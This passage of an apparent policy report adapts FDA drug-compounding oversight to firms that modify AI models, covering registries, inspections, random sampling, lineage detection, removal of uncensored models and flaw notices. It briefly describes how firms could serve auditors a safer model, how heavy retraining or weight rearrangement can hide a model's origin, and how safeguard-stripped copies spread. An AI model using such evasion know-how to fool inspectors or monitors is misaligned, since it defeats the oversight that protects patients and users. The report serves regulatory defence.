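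A firm can also register one part of its business and do the riskier work in another. Empower has had a registered outsourcing facility in Houston since 2016, yet the FDA's September 2026 complaint about mass-produced copies concerned its work as a traditional pharmacy. An AI tier should therefore require a company to register itself, its affiliates and all the versions they supply, instead of letting it choose which products to register.

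Customers can make registration a condition of doing business, as hospitals did with drug compounders. The conditions that helped hospitals do this also exist in parts of the AI market, where hospitals, banks and government departments have professional purchasing staff, worry about liability and can look up a supplier. The firm could have reason to register even if only some customers insist on it. Suppose it has 40 clients, each paying $75,000 a year, and keeps half of that after the cost of serving them. Losing seven clients would cost it $262,500 a year, more than the $242,000 it would spend on registering. A regulator could start by writing to hospitals, as the FDA did, and governments could require registration in their own contracts.

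But a buyer who checks only for registration may learn little. The FDA had not yet inspected 40 of the 98 facilities on its register in August 2026. Some were new, and the agency waits until a facility has begun production, but a hospital would be wrong to treat all 98 as equally proven. The Outsourcing Facilities Association itself has suggested asking how the FDA could publicly distinguish compliant facilities from the others. An AI register should show when each version last passed its tests, which uses those tests covered, and whether anyone outside the firm repeated them.

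Insurers could strengthen the incentive to register by charging unregistered modifiers more or refusing to cover them. This is plausible because a registered firm's test records would help an insurer estimate the risk, but the compounding studies contain no direct evidence that insurers led compounders to register. This pressure would also affect only firms that want insurance.

Platforms that host models can influence some modifiers that have no paying customers. A platform could ask companies for a registration number before it lists their versions for commercial use, check the number automatically, and rank unregistered versions lower in its search results. Repackagers that depend on a large audience would have good reason to comply. Requiring registration from every hobbyist would drive people to other platforms and do little to improve safety.

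None of this would reach someone who strips a model's safeguards and shares the file anonymously. But buyers' records can help a regulator find companies that should register and don't. The HHS Office of Inspector General gave the FDA a list of the unregistered compounders that hospitals had named, and FDA inspectors confirmed that some were selling drugs without prescriptions. An AI regulator could similarly ask hospitals who supplies their models and compare the answers with its register.

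## Inspecting modified versions and withdrawing unsafe ones

A regulator with a register knows which firms to visit. The effect of those visits on safety depends on what inspectors look for, how often they come and what happens when they find a problem. The FDA has inspected drug compounders far more often since the 2012 outbreak, so there is now a long record to judge by.

### Routine, complaint-driven and follow-up visits

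FDA's *Compounding Inspections and Oversight Frequently Asked Questions* describes three kinds of inspection. Surveillance inspections are routine. For-cause inspections follow a complaint, a report of serious injury or a suspicion of contamination. Follow-up inspections check whether a company has fixed the problems inspectors found earlier. For-cause and follow-up inspections take priority over routine ones.

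Only outsourcing facilities are inspected on a routine schedule, so inspections of other compounders are more often for cause. GAO counted 265 inspections of pharmacies and other unregistered compounders between May 2012 and April 2016, and 46 percent were for cause, compared with 8 percent of the first 75 inspections of outsourcing facilities.

Inspectors also apply different standards to the two types of facility. In a traditional pharmacy, they check compliance with section 503A and look for insanitary conditions, such as dead insects in a ceiling. In an outsourcing facility, they also check compliance with federal manufacturing standards.

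An inspector who sees significant problems gives the company a written list of observations, called a Form 483. The company can reply, and the FDA then decides whether to close the case, refer it to the state, hold a meeting or send a warning letter. In serious cases, the FDA can seize drugs or ask a court for an injunction. The recalls GAO counted were voluntary. The FDA asked for a recall after two of the 265 inspections, but none took place.

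### What inspectors found

| Inspections | Number | With written observations | Warning letters | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding pharmacies, February 2002 to May 2012 | 194 | 63 (32 percent) | At least 31 | Not reported |
| Unregistered compounders, May 2012 to April 2016 | 265 | 228 (86 percent) | 81 | 72 |
| Outsourcing facilities, March 2014 to April 2016 | 75 | About 64 (85 percent) | 24 | 15 |

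The middle row includes a campaign in early 2013 against 31 pharmacies that the FDA considered high-risk. Inspectors recorded problems at 30 of them, and the other was not making sterile drugs.

More recent results look much the same. The FDA register for February 27, 2026 listed 91 outsourcing facilities. Inspectors had visited 58 of them and written observations about 57 at the latest visit. Eight of the 58 visits had led to a warning letter, five to a milder letter and four to a meeting. The FDA had closed about seven cases and had not decided what to do about the other 34, one of which dated from November 2023. The register showed no recall after any of these visits.

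Much of the FDA's recent enforcement hasn't depended on visits. According to the FDA compliance report, 58 of the 72 warning letters the agency sent about compounding in 2025 were the letters about misleading advertising described earlier.

### How long one full round would take

The table shows the number of compounders divided by the number of inspections a year. The last column leaves out visits to check on earlier failures, since these don't bring inspectors to a new place. The figures for outsourcing facilities come from FDA's *Annual Report to Congress Compounding Quality Act FY 2024* and the following year's report.

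| Group | Compounders | Inspections a year | Years per round | Years per round without repeat visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing facilities, fiscal 2023 | 72 | 18 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Outsourcing facilities, fiscal 2024 | 83 | 33 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Outsourcing facilities, fiscal 2025 | 93 | 42 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Pharmacies specializing in compounding that make sterile drugs | About 3,000 | 67 (2012–16) | 45 | 53 |
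| All community pharmacies that compound | About 26,000 | 67 (2012–16) | About 390 | About 460 |

In 2016 the FDA aimed to inspect each outsourcing facility every 12 to 18 months. With 93 facilities, that would take 62 to 93 inspections a year. The agency is still well short of that, although its pace has more than doubled since 2023.

The estimate for traditional pharmacies rests on old data. *FDA’s Gottlieb Weighs in on the Drug Quality and Security Act (DQSA)*, published in Pharma's Almanac, quotes the FDA commissioner giving a slightly later total of more than 400 inspections by June 2017, including 109 at outsourcing facilities. If the count began with the 2013 act, the agency inspected about 83 other compounders a year, and inspecting all 3,000 once would take 36 years. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025 covers neither traditional pharmacies nor outsourcing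 facilities, so it can't be used to update this figure.

State inspectors visit more often. In GAO's 2016 survey, 21 states reported inspecting their sterile compounding pharmacies at least once a year, and another 11 at least every two years. But 21 states had trouble keeping to their schedules for pharmacies and other compounders. One had 46 inspectors for more than 1,000 sterile compounding pharmacies, and another had none, so the five members of its pharmacy board did the inspections.

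### Why a high rate of findings proves little

The FDA chose many of these pharmacies because it already suspected them, so the figures don't show that almost every compounder is dangerous. It selected pharmacies for the 2013 campaign using earlier warning letters, complaints and injury reports, and 15 of the 31 had at least one reported death. Also, a Form 483 records what an inspector saw and is not a final decision that the company broke the law.

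The rate also depends on how hard inspectors look and what they count. It rose from 32 to 86 percent between the first two rows of the table, probably because inspectors became stricter after the outbreak rather than because pharmacies became almost three times as bad. Until August 2016, inspectors also sometimes cited traditional pharmacies for breaking manufacturing standards that the law exempted them from.

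Finding many problems also doesn't show that inspection works. That would require evidence that inspected companies went on to make safer drugs than they would have without inspection. FDA's *Compounding Oversight and Compliance Actions* reports that some compounders were still breaking the law when inspectors returned. In fiscal 2025, 17 of the 42 inspections of outsourcing facilities followed up on earlier failures.

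Some inspections clearly helped. In March 2013, an inspector's sample of an injectable solution turned out to contain bacteria, and the pharmacy recalled all of its sterile products, more than 50. The recall may well have prevented infections, although nobody can know how many.

A regulator could learn much more by choosing some of its visits at random. If inspectors found serious problems at 30 of 100 randomly chosen pharmacies, the share of all pharmacies with such problems would probably be between 22 and 40 percent. To find out whether inspection helps, the regulator could randomly choose some companies to visit more often than others, then buy and test products from both groups.

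GAO found that in 2013 the FDA could not readily say how its 194 earlier inspections had ended. Staff had filed some visits to compounders under drug manufacturers. Some final decisions existed only on paper, and in other cases the database held a district office's recommendation instead. GAO told the agency to fix this, but in June 2016 the database still did not consistently show final results. An AI inspectorate should record the reason for each visit, the exact version it tested, the result and the final decision in a standard format from the start.

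### Checking the process or the model

An AI inspector could examine either how a modifier does its work or the model it produces. Few modifiers will face either kind of inspection under current law, since even Illinois's audit rule covers only large frontier developers.

To examine the process, the inspector would pick a release and ask for its data records, test logs and version history. These records should show which notes or conversations went into the training, whether the firm tested the release before delivering it, and what it did after a failure. The version history may also show that the firm ran a test five times and kept only the best result. This kind of inspection provides some evidence about the firm's next release as well as the current one.

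FDA officials told GAO that a pharmacy could clean up its premises or alter its records while inspectors waited for a warrant. A software firm could replace a model file in seconds. The inspector should therefore get a copy of the model from one of the firm's customers and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. If the model runs only on the firm's servers, the inspector should test it through an ordinary customer account, so that the firm can't send the test prompts to a safer version.

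The inspector can then repeat the firm's own safety test. Suppose the firm logged 20 harmful answers to 1,140 prompts, and the inspector gets 45 using the same judge and settings. If the two versions were the same, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 tests. The firm must explain the gap, which may have an innocent cause, such as a change in the standing instructions.

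The FDA warns buyers that an inspection is "a snapshot in time", since conditions at a facility can change after the inspector leaves. This matters less for a model, which stays the same unless someone alters its file, settings, filters or tools. The inspector still needs to look at the firm's process because the firm may release a new version next month.

### Recognizing an undeclared descendant

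Sometimes an inspector needs to know whether one model descends from another, for instance when the possible parent has a known flaw and the second model's maker hasn't declared its origin. Inspectors can't use a file's fingerprint to establish this once anyone has changed the file.

An inspector who has both models' weights usually compares them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have almost unrelated weights, even when their designs are identical. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A strong match is therefore hard to explain unless one model descends from the other or both share an ancestor.

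An inspector who can only send prompts can compare the models' answers instead. A descendant tends to match its parent's word choices more often than an unrelated model does. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated models may have learned from the same texts, and a distilled model may imitate another without sharing its weights.

Either test becomes less reliable as the changes get larger. Training a model for much longer, merging several parent models or removing parts of a model can hide a relationship, and some rearrangements of the weights defeat a simple comparison without changing the model's behaviour. An error rate measured on lightly fine-tuned models therefore doesn't apply to heavily altered ones.

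Even a good test will flag many unrelated models if descendants are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 uploads are undeclared descendants of a flawed model, and a test detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 180 descendants and 98 unrelated models, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. A match should therefore lead to questions for the maker, who can answer with training records, rather than to automatic removal. The absence of a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

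### What random checks would catch

Suppose a host lists 10,000 modified versions, one of which is unsafe, and an inspector can test 200 of them. A random sample of that size has a 2 percent chance of including the unsafe version. If the test detects an unsafe version only 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching it falls to 1.6 percent.

The chance of finding at least one unsafe version rises with the number of unsafe versions. If there are k of them and the test is perfect, the chance is roughly 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

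| Unsafe versions among the 10,000 | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent |
| 35 | 51 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent |

Random checks are thus a reasonable way to learn that a problem is common and a poor way to find one particular bad model.

Choosing versions by downloads lets the inspector cover a larger share of downloads with the same number of checks. On Hugging Face, the top 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads. If the 10,000 versions followed the same pattern, the inspector could test the top 150 and use the other 50 checks on a random sample of the remaining 9,850. The checked versions would then account for about 99 percent of downloads, compared with an average of 2 percent for a purely random sample. If an unsafe version is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, the chance of catching it is still 2 percent, but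 a rarely downloaded version has only a 0.5 percent chance of being checked.

Download counts are a poor guide to misuse, so the inspector should use some of the 50 spare checks on versions that people have reported or that makers advertise as having no safeguards. The rest should stay random, because only random checks can show how common unsafe versions are among those nobody has complained about.

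Random checks also deter firms that release often. If each release has a 2 percent chance of being checked, a firm with 80 releases a year has an 80 percent chance of at least one check. Random checks do little to deter someone who uploads a single model and disappears.

### Recalling a drug and removing a model

When a check finds an unsafe version, the regulator wants people to stop using it. How much of the drug recall process applies depends on where the model runs.

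| Step | Drug recall | Model on a paid service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the product | Lot number on the label | Provider's version record | Fingerprint for exact copies; comparison of weights for altered ones |
| Find who has it | Sales records | Customer accounts | The host's download records, if it keeps them; nothing for copies passed on |
| Stop new supply | Stop shipping | Switch the version off | Every host removes its copy |
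| Stop use | Customers return or destroy the stock | Happens at once | Each user decides |
| When the danger ends without action | When customers have used up the stock or it expires | When the provider retires the version | Possibly never |

Withdrawing a model from a paid service works better than a drug recall, but it can be too abrupt. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge notes needs some warning and a replacement, unless the flaw is dangerous enough to justify an immediate stop.

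The cause of a fault should determine how many versions a firm withdraws. The pharmacy with bacteria in one product recalled more than 50 products because it could no longer vouch for how it made any of them. If an inspector finds that one of a firm's 40 versions is unsafe because of a bad batch of client data, the firm can withdraw only that version. If the fault lies in a training procedure that the firm used for ten clients, it should suspend all ten clients' versions until it has tested them.

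### Counting copies of models without safeguards

Removing a modified version from a host is least effective when its makers stripped the safeguards on purpose, because users want such versions and keep sharing them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) counts these versions on Hugging Face. The team searched for those published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. It then sorted these with OpenAI's GPT-5, leaving 12,360 relevant repositories (pages that hold a model's files).

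Of these, 3,471 were original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 were compressed redistributions, copies that someone had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. The rest were merged models and datasets. Originals had an average of 2.4 redistributions each, but the spread was very uneven. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 redistributions, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to 1.9.

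The makers and the people who repackage their models are mostly different. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the makers also redistributed. Of the makers, 61 percent had published only one such model. Three accounts published 52 percent of all redistributions. The supply is also growing faster. About 89 new originals appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

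These numbers are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The counts are of repositories, so one model in three file formats may be counted three times. They leave out private copies and most other hosts. The averages also don't show that every model has a surviving copy, since many originals may have none.

### What removal can still achieve

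If a host tries to remove an original model and its two copies, and has a 90 percent chance of finding each file, the chance that at least one of the three survives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With nine copies, it is 65 percent. Because removing only the original leaves every copy in place, hosts should search for the whole family by fingerprint and declared parent each time they take down a model.

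10a Labs suggests that acting on the few large redistributors would have the widest effect. If Hugging Face removed all the relevant files from the top three accounts, about 4,200 of the 8,164 redistributions would disappear. It should remove only those files, not whole accounts, because one of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which the study counted only 364. Other accounts might then start redistributing the models, particularly if they can still find the originals.

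There has been one partial test of removal. After the team collected its data, one of the three accounts and its 936 redistributions disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that downstream copies persist but doesn't say how many. Searching for each of the 936 a few months later would give better evidence about removal than counting the copies that existed beforehand.

Even incomplete removal probably reduces casual use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models, and coincided with the growth of Ollama, which lets people install a model with one command. Of the applications' description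 pages, 43 percent mentioned Ollama and 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

If convenience drives use, making a model harder to get should reduce its use. The evidence that convenience matters is only about timing, and interest in AI applications of every kind was growing at the same time. Still, removing the model from the easiest sources would at least break applications that fetch it from them automatically and stop people who would never search an obscure site. It would not affect a determined attacker who already has the file.

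Removal matters more for a version that is unsafe by accident. A hospital won't want to keep using a model that gives wrong doses, but it has to know about the problem. The host should therefore replace the file with a notice that explains what was wrong and where to find a corrected version. If the page were blank, the hospital might think the file had moved.

### Warning everyone who built on a flawed model

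Suppose Google discovers that a released version of MedGemma gives wrong doses for small children. Hundreds of derivatives, including the Portuguese clinic's, may have the same flaw, and correcting the original would not fix them.

A drug regulator can reach every registered manufacturer at once. In 2025, after children in India died from contaminated cough syrup, the FDA wrote to all registered drug manufacturers reminding them to test ingredients at risk of contamination for the industrial chemical responsible, although it had no sign that American products contained it. A model registry would make it possible to send the same kind of message to everyone who had named MedGemma as a parent model.

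The warning would miss anyone whose version descends from one whose maker didn't declare which model they had modified. If nine in ten modifiers declare which model they modified, a warning that follows those declarations reaches 59 percent of fifth-generation versions and less than 2 percent of fortieth-generation versions. In 10a Labs' data, 6.3 percent of repositories had no identifiable original, mostly because someone had repackaged a renamed model without saying where it came from. Comparing weights could identify some of the undeclared originals.

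Hosts could reach some private modifiers, such as the clinic, by offering safety notices to anyone who downloads a model and asking only for an email address. Programs that run models could also check a file's fingerprint against a public list of flawed versions and show a warning. This check would catch unchanged copies and any small adapter that still loads the original file, as the clinic's does, but it would miss a version with new weights until someone added its fingerprint to the list.

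A useful notice would identify the affected versions by fingerprint, describe the flaw and its likely harm, and include a short test. The test is essential because some derivatives won't have the flaw. A modifier may have trained it away by chance, or may use the model for something unrelated to dosing. The notice should also include any available correction and a deadline for registered modifiers to report what they found.

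If the flaw is a wrong dose, the developer should tell everyone immediately. If the flaw is a simple way to make the model help an attacker, a detailed public notice could cause harm before anyone has fixed their version. In that case, the developer could warn registered modifiers and hosts first and publish the details a few weeks later, although with hundreds of recipients the details may leak sooner.

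Many recipients will do nothing. In 2025, the FDA contacted companies whose entries in its list of drugs appeared out of date. The companies corrected more than 5,000 entries, and the agency deactivated about 10,900 others, some of which may have been for drugs no longer sold. Those companies were registered and had a legal duty to reply, so a registry should expect a worse response from hobbyists. It should mark any version whose maker hasn't answered as untested for the flaw, so that a hospital choosing a model knows this.
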